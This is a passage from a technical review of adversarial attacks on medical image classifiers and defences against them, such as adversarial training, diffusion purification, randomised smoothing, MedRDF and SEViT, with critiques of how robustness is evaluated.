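Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, to recognise five findings and the absence of any. They trained it on clean images for six epochs, then on both clean images and images attacked by ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, weighting the clean loss at 0.6 and the attacked loss at 0.4.

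Adversarial training lowered the average AUC on clean images only slightly, from 0.878 to 0.876. The table shows the AUC of the adversarially trained network under attacks computed on the network itself and under attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50. MI-FGSM is an iterated version of FGSM in which each step keeps some of the previous step's direction.

| Attack | Computed on the network itself | Transferred from ResNet-50 |
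|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.858 | 0.840 |
| PGD | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.804 | 0.804 |

The apparently strong protection, with almost no downside, may reflect weak attacks. An attacker with full access to the classifier should do much more damage than one who works through a substitute model, but here MI-FGSM did equally well with either approach, and FGSM did better through the substitute.

A second reason for caution is that, in the team's tests on the undefended network, the AUC under PGD began to rise again once the perturbation budget reached 0.3. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a well-run attack can't do less damage with it. PGD must have missed more damaging perturbations.

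It is also hard to tell how much the training helped, because the team seems to have attacked the two networks with different perturbation budgets. PGD lowered the undefended network's AUC to 0.027 with a budget of 0.3, about 19 times what the team seems to have used against the trained network.

The protection from adversarial training weakened quickly when attacks exceeded the training budget. At budgets above about 0.03, twice the training budget, Rao and colleagues got better results by also scrambling and smoothing some pixels before classification. However, the comparison favours this combined defence, because they attacked it only with images computed for the undefended network, while they attacked the adversarially trained network with images computed for that network.

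Some researchers have also changed the pretraining. In self-supervised learning, the network first trains on unlabelled images from the target domain, for example by learning to undo a transformation applied to them. In *Self-Supervision vs. Transfer Learning*, Anand, Tank and colleagues combined this with adversarial training to classify chest X-rays and outline structures in MRI scans. They report that the combination needed fewer labelled images for similar accuracy and resisted FGSM and PGD attacks better than transfer learning or self-supervision alone.

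Self-supervision probably contributes less to this robustness than adversarial training. Navarro, Watanabe and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, found it more robust than ordinary training for detecting pneumonia in X-rays, but they tested degraded images rather than images optimised to mislead the network. On everyday photographs, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports an advantage under attack that shrinks considerably after fine-tuning, which most clinical classifiers undergo. Wang and colleagues, whose universal pattern defeated several pathology foundation models, also note that these models are mostly self-supervised.

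### Cancer images and vision transformers

*Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Umrao and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversarial training made classifiers of cancer in CT scans, mammograms and MRI scans more robust, but helped less against stronger attacks. For the same three kinds of image, the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives accuracies of 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4% under attack with a budget of 0.004, about one grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1. It adds that adversarial training rarely restores the original performance.

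Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, asked whether a different architecture could provide the same robustness without adversarial training. A convolutional network such as ResNet slides small filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how each patch relates to all the others.

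The team trained both kinds of model to sort kidney cancers into three types, using tissue images from 897 patients. They tested the models on images from 249 patients at another hospital. For adversarial training, they used PGD with a budget of 0.0015. The table shows the AUC under PGD attacks of increasing size.

| Network | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
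| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Without adversarial training, the transformer was much more robust than ResNet. To test whether its size or larger pretraining set explained this, the team attacked BiT, a bigger relative of ResNet with more pretraining. BiT was at least as easy to attack as ResNet under most of the attacks, so neither explanation fits. The transformer had smaller gradients, so a given change in the pixels changed its output less.

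In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' table, the adversarially trained ResNet had a higher AUC than either vision transformer under all three attacks. Their conclusion that pathology should rely on vision transformers is therefore stronger than the table supports.

The effect of adversarial training on performance with clean images depended on the task. On the harder task of sorting stomach cancers into two types, it lowered the ResNet's clean AUC from 0.782 to 0.754. Under the largest of the three attacks, it raised the AUC from 0.000 to 0.595, which is still not far above guessing. On kidney cancers, the team also tried dual batch normalisation, a technique from *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021). The technique keeps separate internal averages for clean and attacked images, so that the attacked images don't distort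 how the network processes clean ones. It gave good protection, but no better than ordinary adversarial training.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of these budgets is only 0.4 of a grey level. In a blinded test, observers began to notice the perturbations only at roughly a hundred times that size, 0.19 for ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer. At a budget of 0.1, attacks changed the answer on about half or more of the image tiles for nearly every network, with or without adversarial training. That budget is below both measured thresholds, though the team considers such attacks less relevant because 0.1 is close to what people can see.

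Their attacks may not have been at full strength either. Even with a budget of 0.1, white-box PGD fooled the undefended ResNet on only 64% of tiles, whereas Finlayson and colleagues fooled theirs on every image with a budget of 0.02.

### Two studies from 2026

*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, February 2026) presents Robust-MAIL, which combines adversarial training with randomness inside the network. It replaces some learned filters with random ones and adds noise to the maps that determine which parts of an image the network emphasises. The table shows accuracy with a budget of 4/255 on images 128 pixels wide. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning.

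| Images | Undefended network, no attack | Robust-MAIL, PGD | Robust-MAIL, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis X-rays | 99.3% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Blood cells | 97.1% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| Skin lesions | 99.4% | 65.6% | 78.6% |
| Mammograms | 96.1% | 54.3% | 70.5% |
| Bowel tissue (PathMNIST) | 93.7% | 45.7% | 58.3% |
| Organs in CT (OrganAMNIST) | 97.1% | 44.2% | 55.6% |

Under PGD, the undefended network scored 0% on skin lesions and 2.6% on the tuberculosis X-rays. Robust-MAIL also beat six other defences in nearly every test. But the study does not report Robust-MAIL's accuracy on clean images, so any loss of accuracy from the defence is unknown. The undefended version was 92.5% accurate on PneumoniaMNIST, the small copy of the Kermany X-rays, but the comparison of defences does not include that dataset.

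The attacks were also weaker than standard AutoAttack and PGD. AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy more than PGD does, but accuracy was higher under AutoAttack on all six collections because Dhar and colleagues computed its perturbations on a separate ResNet-101 and transferred them to the network being tested. They computed the PGD perturbations from the tested network's own gradient, but that network drew new random noise before classifying each image, so the perturbations were computed for a slightly different network.

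Dhar and colleagues also report a step size of 10/255, which is larger than the full width of the budget (−4/255 to +4/255). Unless this is a misprint, every step moved each pixel to an edge of the budget, and the search could never settle on a value in between. A careful attacker may therefore be able to push accuracy well below the reported PGD figures. The tests also vary only the random components, so they don't show how much the adversarial training contributed.

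A June 2026 study by Balli and colleagues concerns a model observer, a program that helps hospitals choose a radiation dose for CT scans. The program looks for faint objects in scans of a plastic test block and estimates how confident a human would be that an object is there. If it can still find the objects at a lower dose, patients may not need the higher one. The team used 30,000 scans and gave clean and attacked images equal weight in training.

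Before adversarial training, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the confidence rating in 52% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 7%, or 13% when training also covered attacks on the object's position. FGSM rarely succeeded with perturbation budgets up to 0.01, but its success rate still reached about 60% near 0.1. Adversarial training did not measurably change the network's ability to find objects in unaltered scans.

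The fall from 52% to 7% is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget, so it should succeed on almost every image against an undefended network. Balli and colleagues rounded the program's continuous score to four classes to fit the attack software, which may have hidden the gradient the attack uses. They didn't run PGD. Their finding that performance on clean images held up is better supported, though the images show plain cylinders in a plastic block, which vary much less than patients do.

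### Protection against one kind of change

Adversarial training only minimises the loss over the perturbations in its inner problem. Nothing in the objective rewards the network for resisting others.

An L∞ limit of 4/255 allows each pixel to change by up to four grey levels. In a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every pixel by four levels produces a perturbation with an L2 size of 224 × 4 = 896 grey levels. An attacker with an L2 limit of 896 could instead change only a square of 10 × 10 pixels, by about 90 levels each. Training under the L∞ limit does not include perturbations like this one.

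In a medical example, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from the image, as well as attacks that add a pattern. The table shows the share of 450 kidney cancer tiles on which each attack succeeded, at the largest setting they tried both with and without adversarial training. AdvDrop's settings use a different scale, so only the change due to training can be compared between the two attacks.

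| Network | AutoAttack, before training | AutoAttack, after | AdvDrop, before training | AdvDrop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 48.7% | 6.9% | 55.8% | 75.8% |
| BiT | 56.9% | 41.6% | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| Vision transformer | 13.3% | 3.8% | 45.1% | 64.4% |

Training on PGD examples protected ResNet and the transformer well against AutoAttack, which, like PGD, adds small changes within an L∞ limit. However, it made both networks more vulnerable to AdvDrop, possibly because they became less sensitive to faint patterns and relied more on the details that AdvDrop removes. BiT became more robust to both attacks.

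A developer can train on several kinds of perturbation at once, but this takes more computing time and probably lowers clean accuracy further. The attacker can then look for a kind that the developer left out.

### What two points of sensitivity are worth

If a screening programme examines 10,000 people and 1% of them have the disease, a classifier with 90% sensitivity finds 90 of the 100 cases. If adversarial training lowers its sensitivity to 88%, it misses two more cases. At a prevalence of 5%, it would miss ten more. A loss of two percentage points in specificity would add 198 false alarms at a prevalence of 1%.

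The benefit depends on how often attackers alter images, and nobody knows this. But it is possible to work out how often they would have to do it for the training to pay off. Let d be the loss of sensitivity, r the sensitivity of the trained classifier under attack, and q the share of diseased patients whose images an attacker alters to hide the disease. If the undefended classifier misses all of those patients, the two classifiers find equally many cases when

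d · (1 − q) = r · q, or q = d / (d + r)

With d = 0.02 and r = 0.70, q is 2.8%. Adversarial training therefore increases the number of cases found only if attackers alter the images of more than about 1 in 36 diseased patients, whatever the prevalence. This threshold rises to 1 in 16 if the trained classifier finds only 30% of cases under attack. It falls to about 1 in 350 if the loss of sensitivity is only 0.2 percentage points.

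The best argument for accepting the loss is that attacks would not be spread evenly. An attacker with a universal perturbation could alter every scan at one clinic for a month, and that clinic's patients would bear all the harm. Adversarial training may also help when there is no attack. The adversarially trained network of Mouton and colleagues was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on degraded OCTMNIST images, so a hospital whose scans are noisier than the training images might gain sensitivity.

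However, the loss of sensitivity is certain and affects patients every day, even at hospitals that are never attacked. Adversarial training protects against only some perturbations, and several of the figures above come from weak attacks, so the benefit is uncertain. Restricting who can alter an image would reduce the risk without lowering sensitivity.

A loss of two points is therefore hard to justify for a programme with no particular reason to expect attacks. A loss of 0.2 points might be acceptable, and the small drops in AUC that Rao and colleagues measured on X-rays and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured on kidney cancers suggest this is sometimes achievable. But the AUC averages over all thresholds, so a small drop can accompany a larger loss of sensitivity at the threshold a hospital uses. A developer would have to measure sensitivity at that threshold before and after adversarial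 training.

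## Cleaning the image, adding randomness, and testing whether a defence works

Adversarial training requires retraining the classifier, which Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021) call impractical in *MedRDF* for medical systems already in use. Other defences leave the classifier unchanged. They clean each image before it reaches the classifier, run the classifier on many noisy copies and take a vote, or combine its answer with those of other classifiers.

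### Removing the perturbation

The simplest way to clean an image is to filter it. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. Perturbations computed with gradients are harder to remove. Xu and colleagues put a median filter in front of a ResNet-18 for chest X-rays and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 0% with or without the filter.

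A denoising network is a more elaborate way to clean an image. The developer trains it on pairs of altered and original images until it can recover the original from the altered one. It works best against perturbations like those it was trained on.

Diffusion models avoid this limitation because their training involves no adversarial examples. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a small amount of random noise to the incoming image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. The model has learned what real images look like, so it tends to rebuild the picture without the attacker's pattern. On everyday photographs and faces, DiffPure did better than adversarial training, often by a large margin. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applied the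 idea to images of tissue where cancer has spread.

The protection has to come from the rebuilding, because the random changes in the added noise largely cancel each other out, as in the earlier worked example, and do not undo the perturbation by themselves. The amount of noise controls how much the model rebuilds. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing diffusion cleaners use too little noise to be robust and are too slow to be practical. But *DBLP* (2025) warns that too many diffusion steps can remove image content along with the perturbation.

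### What cleaning can erase

Losing detail matters more in a medical scan than in an ordinary photograph because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a lesion often occupies only a few pixels. A median filter applied over squares of 3 × 3 pixels erases a bright spot of 2 × 2 pixels, because at most four of the nine pixels in any square are bright. In an X-ray shrunk from 2,000 pixels wide to 224, that spot represents about 18 × 18 pixels of the original.

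Some cleaning methods reduce accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. In tests by Xu and colleagues, randomly resizing and padding the X-rays lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.4% to 66.2%. ComDefend, a network that compresses and rebuilds the image, lowered it to 88.3%. Lost lesions may not be the only cause, since a classifier can also perform poorly on images at an unfamiliar scale. Rao and colleagues also note that scrambling and smoothing pixels reduces accuracy on unattacked X-rays.

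A diffusion model trained mostly on healthy images might redraw a small lesion as healthy tissue. This error would be hard to notice because the result would look like a normal scan, and average accuracy would hardly change if such lesions were rare. A developer would have to test the model on unaltered scans with small or unusual lesions, and keep the original image for the clinician.

### Voting over noisy copies

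Randomised smoothing can give a mathematical guarantee. The system adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and independent for each pixel. Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an L2 size below

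R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a guarantee of this kind is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from the same probabilities.

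The guarantee holds because a perturbation only shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the shifted distribution still overlaps the original. With two classes, the leading answer's probability after a shift of length d is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Suppose σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, with pixels running from 0 to 1. Then

R = 0.125 · (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

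A shift of 0.16 leaves the leading answer with at least 74% of the votes, and a shift of 0.32 leaves it with at least 50%. On the scale of 255 grey levels, 0.32 is about 82 levels. Spread evenly over a 299 × 299 pixel image, that is 82/299, or about a quarter of a grey level per pixel.

The noise is far larger than the perturbation it protects against. A σ of 0.25 is a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, and the classifier has to assign the same class to 90% of these noisy copies. More noise gives a larger radius for the same pA, but it also hides signs of the disease, so pA falls.

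R would have to exceed 1.17 to guarantee the answer against every change of one grey level per pixel, which at σ = 0.25 requires a pA above 99.9998%. The system can only estimate pA by sampling, and to be 99.9% sure that pA is that high, it would need about five million noisy copies, all with the same answer.

On everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet images against perturbations with an L2 size below 0.5, or about a third of a grey level per value in a colour image 224 pixels wide. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), noise of this kind gives guarantees only against perturbations of limited L2 size, and researchers have tried other kinds of noise to cover perturbations of other shapes.

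The guarantee holds against every attack within R, including ones nobody has invented yet. But it only ensures that the answer stays the same, so if the vote misses a pneumonia on the original image, it will also miss it on the altered one.

### MedRDF

MedRDF applies this kind of voting to clinical images, with a filter to limit the damage done by the noise. For each image, it does the following:

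1. Make 10,000 copies and add random noise to each. The main version uses salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.
2. Clean each copy with a median filter.
3. Classify each copy with the existing classifier.
4. Return the most common answer, or no answer if the two leading classes are too close for a statistical test to separate.

The filter is essential. With Gaussian noise and no filter, the ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered X-rays was 28.8%, worse than guessing among three classes. Adding a median filter raised it to 94.2%.

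Xu and colleagues tested MedRDF on 28 × 28 pixel photographs of skin lesions and on chest X-rays from the COVID-19 Radiography Database. They used 1,200 X-rays showing COVID-19, 1,345 showing viral pneumonia and 1,341 normal ones, and set aside a tenth for testing. The database is probably the merged Kaggle collection described earlier, so the classifier may recognise COVID-19 partly by the patient's age.

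The table shows accuracy on the X-rays for a ResNet-18, with a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | No attack | Repeated FGSM, 7 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median filter alone | 94.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 67.6% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| TRADES | 87.6% | 72.0% | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| MedRDF | 91.2% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 90.4% |

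On the skin lesion images, MedRDF raised accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 0% to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.1% to 69.0%.

MedRDF also reports how decisive the vote was with a score, K · (nA − nB)/n, where K is the number of classes, n is the number of copies, and nA and nB are the votes for the two leading classes. With three classes and a vote of 7,000 to 2,000 out of 10,000, the score is 1.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that a doctor should review any three-class result that scores below 1. For a ResNet-50 on unaltered X-rays, this would send 7.8% of the images for review, including most of those the system got wrong. Another 1.4% of the images had a wrong diagnosis with a score above the threshold.

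The robust accuracies are less convincing. Xu and colleagues describe no attack that takes the noise and the filter into account, and several of their results suggest that the attacks were badly aimed:

- A single FGSM step lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 84.6%, while 100 steps of PGD left it at 89.6%.
- PGD with seven steps left accuracy at 93.2%, higher than the 91.2% on unaltered images.
- Two attacks that used only the classifier's outputs lowered accuracy to about 87%, so they did more damage than PGD.
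- In a test of a ResNet-50 with stronger noise, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 89.4% as the attack budget grew from 0 to 16/255.

A well-run attack can't do less damage with a larger budget, more steps or more knowledge. The perturbations in these tests were probably effective against the bare network but not against the system with the filter. If the team attacked the adversarially trained networks directly, the comparison in the table is strongly biased in MedRDF's favour.

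The smoothing guarantee doesn't cover these results. It requires Gaussian noise, and MedRDF's main version uses salt-and-pepper noise. Xu and colleagues prove only that the sampled vote rarely differs from the vote that infinitely many copies would give. Their Gaussian version could have a guaranteed radius, but it would be small. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and 99.9% of copies agree, the radius R is 0.31. A change of 8/255 at every pixel of a 224 × 224 image has an L2 size of 7.0, more than 20 times as large.

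### SEViT

An attack that fools one classifier may not fool another, so a system can combine several. Training several networks takes a lot of computation, and *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification* (Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar, 2022) describes a way to get several predictions from a single vision transformer with less.

The transformer passes the patches of the image through twelve blocks, each of which updates a list of numbers for every patch. Almalik and colleagues noticed that an attack hardly changed these lists in the early blocks but changed them a lot in the late ones. They therefore trained a separate small classifier on the lists from each of the first five blocks. The transformer stays the same, and the final diagnosis is a majority vote among the five classifiers and the transformer's own output.

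They used 7,000 chest X-rays, labelled as tuberculosis or normal, and 3,662 fundus photographs, labelled as diabetic retinopathy or normal. They divided the images at random and do not mention separating them by patient. The next table shows accuracy when the transformer votes with randomly chosen early classifiers. The attack is AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The largest budget, 0.03, is nearly eight grey levels.

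| Images | Early classifiers in the vote | No attack | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 1 | 94.3% | 92.6% | 81.1% | 60.1% |
| Chest X-ray | 4 | 95.3% | 94.9% | 92.1% | 87.3% |
| Fundus | 1 | 84.3% | 42.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| Fundus | 4 | 85.4% | 78.6% | 80.1% | 79.7% |

Without the early classifiers, the transformer scored 96.4% on unaltered X-rays and 97.6% on unaltered fundus photographs. The defence therefore lowers the score by one or two percentage points on X-rays but by twelve on fundus photographs, a drop far too large for a screening programme. Early blocks may not yet have combined the patches well enough to recognise faint signs of retinopathy.

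In these tests, the attacker knew the transformer but not the early classifiers, and computed every perturbation to change the transformer's output alone. Such an attack has no reason to disturb the early blocks. An attacker who knew about the defence could add up the losses of all the classifiers and raise the total:

L(transformer) + L(classifier 1) + … + L(classifier 5)

Almalik and colleagues leave this test to future work, but they cite two reasons to expect a worse result. One team found that combining a convolutional network with a vision transformer did not withstand attackers with full knowledge. Another made stronger attacks on transformers by targeting the intermediate blocks as well as the output. SEViT's successor, *SEDA* (2023), adds adversarial training and defensive distillation to the same design.

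### When a defence only hides the gradient

A defence can garble the gradient, as noted earlier, so that PGD fails even though adversarial examples exist within the budget.

Suppose a cleaner rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 grey levels. Changing a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect, because both round to 96. The gradient of the rounded image is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD stays where it started. But changing a pixel from 103 to 105 changes its rounded value from 96 to 112, so a change of two levels becomes a change of 16. Rounding therefore makes some attacks easier, but PGD can't find them by following this gradient.

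An adaptive attacker can use a method called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which was introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker runs the image x through the real cleaner t, but replaces the cleaner with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute does nothing at all:

∇ₓL(θ, t(x), y) ≈ ∇_z L(θ, z, y) at z = t(x)

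This often works because a cleaner has to keep the image recognisable, so its output is close to its input.

Randomness hides the gradient in another way, because each run points in a slightly different direction. The attacker can average over many random draws, as in the computation of an adversarial patch. This method is called EOT (expectation over transformation):

(1/n) · Σ ∇ₓL(θ, tᵢ(x), y)

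The average shows which changes raise the loss for most draws.

Pang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-enhanced reconstruction as plug-in defenders against adversarial perturbations*, tested several cleaners against attackers who knew the defence and had a budget of 8/255. When one of these cleaners, an older denoising network called HGD, protected a ResNet-32 on photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 92.3% under FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the defence look almost perfect. Random rotations and similar changes also failed on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the averaging attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

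Their own defence uses two rebuilding networks trained so that their gradients point in different directions. On CIFAR-10, with the same classifier, it kept 19.5% accuracy under PGD and 28.2% under AutoAttack. These figures are better than those of the other cleaners but too low for clinical use. The design deliberately makes gradients less useful, so a better attack may lower the figures further.

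AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss function. The third searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, using only the classifier's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly after all four attacks. Because Square Attack doesn't need the gradient, it can expose a defence that only hides the gradient.

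AutoAttack is a minimum standard and does not replace an attack designed for the defence being tested. Pang and colleagues measured 4.8% accuracy for the random changes under AutoAttack, but 0% under their averaging attack. Researchers can also run AutoAttack against the wrong target, as Dhar and colleagues did when they computed its perturbations on a separate network.

Diffusion cleaners are especially hard to test because they run a large network many times in a row and draw new noise as they go. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), earlier adaptive attacks failed because computing a gradient through the whole chain took too much memory, the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control, and the result changed from run to run. *DiffAttack* overcame these problems and broke the defences. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) explains that attackers can limit memory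 use by computing the gradient one segment of the chain at a time.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tested a diffusion-based defence with two attacks. The first replaced the diffusion model with a simpler network when computing gradients, and failed. The second computed gradients through the entire defence and succeeded, but it took two high-end graphics cards two days to attack 64 correctly classified images. A team with less computing power might have stopped after the first attack and wrongly concluded that the defence was robust.

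### Pitfalls in tests of chest X-ray classifiers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and 2021 and found weak attacks among several problems. Fourteen studies used attacks that could have been strong, such as PGD, but with few steps and small budgets. All 16 used a single X-ray dataset, nine tested only one architecture, and nine considered only two classes. Five included an attacker without full access to the model. Only two tested strong defences, while five others used weak or broken ones.

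The team then ran its own tests on seven networks that recognise up to 18 findings. Six were DenseNet-121s trained on different data, and the seventh was a ResNet. It took 5,120 test images each from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest, a Spanish collection of 160,000 X-rays.

Because one X-ray can show several diseases, they measured k-accuracy, the share of the k most likely true findings that are also among the classifier's k most likely predictions. If the true findings are atelectasis, effusion and infiltration, and the classifier's top three are atelectasis, effusion and a mass, the score for k = 3 is 67%. The table shows k-accuracy under PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255, for k = 1 and then k = 3.

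| Training data | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.8%, 21.4% | 34.4%, 43.0% | 3.3%, 13.9% |
| CheXpert | 1.6%, 6.3% | 0.9%, 9.0% | 1.3%, 19.5% |
| PadChest | 8.3%, 34.9% | 11.8%, 22.7% | 12.1%, 53.6% |
| All three | 4.8%, 32.1% | 5.6%, 19.1% | 8.6%, 37.7% |

The ranking of the networks changed with the test images and with k. On ChestX-ray14 images, the network trained on ChestX-ray14 did best for k = 1, but the one trained on PadChest did best of these four for k = 3. Training on all three collections did not make the network more robust than training on one. A team that used only one dataset and one measure could therefore have found any of several networks to be the best.

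Ghamizi and colleagues also argue that some wrong answers are worse than others. They designed a targeted attack that pushes the classifier towards findings that rarely occur with the original one. Infiltration often occurs with atelectasis, for example, but rarely with pneumothorax. This attack lowered the k = 1 score of the ChestX-ray14 network from 13.8% to 2.7%. The team measured risk by the probability the classifier gave to such unlikely findings, and none of the usual measures tracked this risk. The network trained on RSNA images ranked as the most robust by two error measures, although its k-accuracy was 0%. Rarity is only a rough guide to harm, because two diseases that seldom occur together can still need the same treatment.

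Their experiments also have pitfalls. The tables omit k-accuracy for unaltered images, so readers can't tell how much of each low score the attack caused. The network trained on all three collections had a k = 1 score of about 2.4% under attacks transferred from other networks, but 4.8% under an attack computed on the network itself. When the team increased the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the k = 1 score rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. They suspect that 25 steps were too few. K-accuracy is also a doubtful measure for an X-ray with one finding, because two of its "three most likely true findings" are absent.

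The evidence that some X-ray networks resist PGD is weak. The broader point has better support, because even the same attack gave different rankings on different data.

### Failures under ordinary image degradation

All these tests ask whether any perturbation within the budget can cause an error. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that a hospital may care more about how often errors occur when images are blurred or badly lit. They define probabilistic robustness as the probability that the classifier still gives the correct answer after a random change:

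PR(x) = P[C(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn at random and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here C(x + δ) is the predicted class and y is the correct one. The two kinds of robustness can be very different. In the earlier worked example, one grey level of random noise barely changed the linear classifier's score, so its probabilistic robustness would be almost 100%. But a chosen pattern of the same size changed the diagnosis, so the classifier's worst-case robustness for that image is zero.

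In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for two networks on PathMNIST, the MedMNIST collection of bowel tissue images. The table shows the networks' probabilistic robustness under four kinds of change, with separate figures for increased and decreased brightness.

| Network | Defocus | Motion blur | Colour saturation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.0% | 40.2% | 77.0% | 62.8%, 76.8% |
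| ResNet-50 | 72.3% | 40.7% | 76.9% | 67.9%, 77.0% |

The ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on clean images, but motion blur raised its errors from about 9 in 100 images to 60 in 100. If 2% of a laboratory's images had this much blur, the model would make about ten extra errors per 1,000 images, even without an attacker. The ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust.

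These figures depend on how strong the blur is and how often it occurs, which a laboratory would have to measure on its own equipment. The results come from one collection of very small images and include no worst-case attack, so they can't show whether the networks that cope best with blur also resist attackers.

Randomised smoothing connects robustness to random noise with robustness to an attacker. When the leading answer is correct, pA is the probability of a correct answer under Gaussian noise, and the formula for R converts that probability into a worst-case guarantee. The small radius in the earlier example shows that good average performance under noise guarantees little protection against an attacker.

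### Tests that a credible study would pass

A reader can judge a claimed defence by whether the researchers did the following:

- Split the data by patient and name the version of the dataset, since version 2 of the Kermany OCT scans has the leakage described earlier.
- State what the attacker knows, and include an attacker who knows the whole defence.
- Give the budget in grey levels, together with the norm, the pixel scale and the image size.
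- Attack the complete system, including every filter, random step and extra classifier. This means using BPDA where the gradient is missing and EOT where it is random, and running AutoAttack as well. For each image, the worst result should count.
- Check that the attack works. It should defeat the undefended classifier, and more steps or a larger budget should never raise accuracy. With a budget of 128 grey levels, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so accuracy should fall to what a fixed answer would score.
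- Report accuracy with and without an attack for the same version of the system, counting any images on which it gives no answer. In their comparison of defences, Xu and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 95.6% for MedRDF on a ResNet-18, which belongs to a version with a different filter. The version with the listed robust accuracies scored 91.2%.
- Give results for each class, especially the share of diseased patients whom the system calls normal. Xu and colleagues and Almalik and colleagues give only overall accuracy, which can hide a classifier that has started to give everyone the same diagnosis.
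- Report the margin of error and repeat the test on images from another hospital. With about 390 test X-rays, as in the MedRDF study, an accuracy of 90% is uncertain by three percentage points either way.
- Measure errors under ordinary blur, noise and changes in brightness separately from errors under attack.
- Ask clinicians to compare cleaned scans with the originals, using unaltered scans that contain small lesions.

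## Who could attack a clinical classifier, and whether a clinician would notice

A hospital needs these defences only if somebody would gain from a false result and could change an image before the software classifies it. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argued that such people exist and that adversarial examples could plausibly move from research into real use in health care. *Science* published the article about a year after the preprint in which Finlayson and colleagues attacked three clinical classifiers and, in the second half, made much of the same case.

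Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues start their argument with how US insurers pay for care. A doctor or hospital usually earns a fee for each service, and the codes on the claim determine how much. Providers want higher payments than insurers want to make. Some providers "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues call this practice rampant and describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry.

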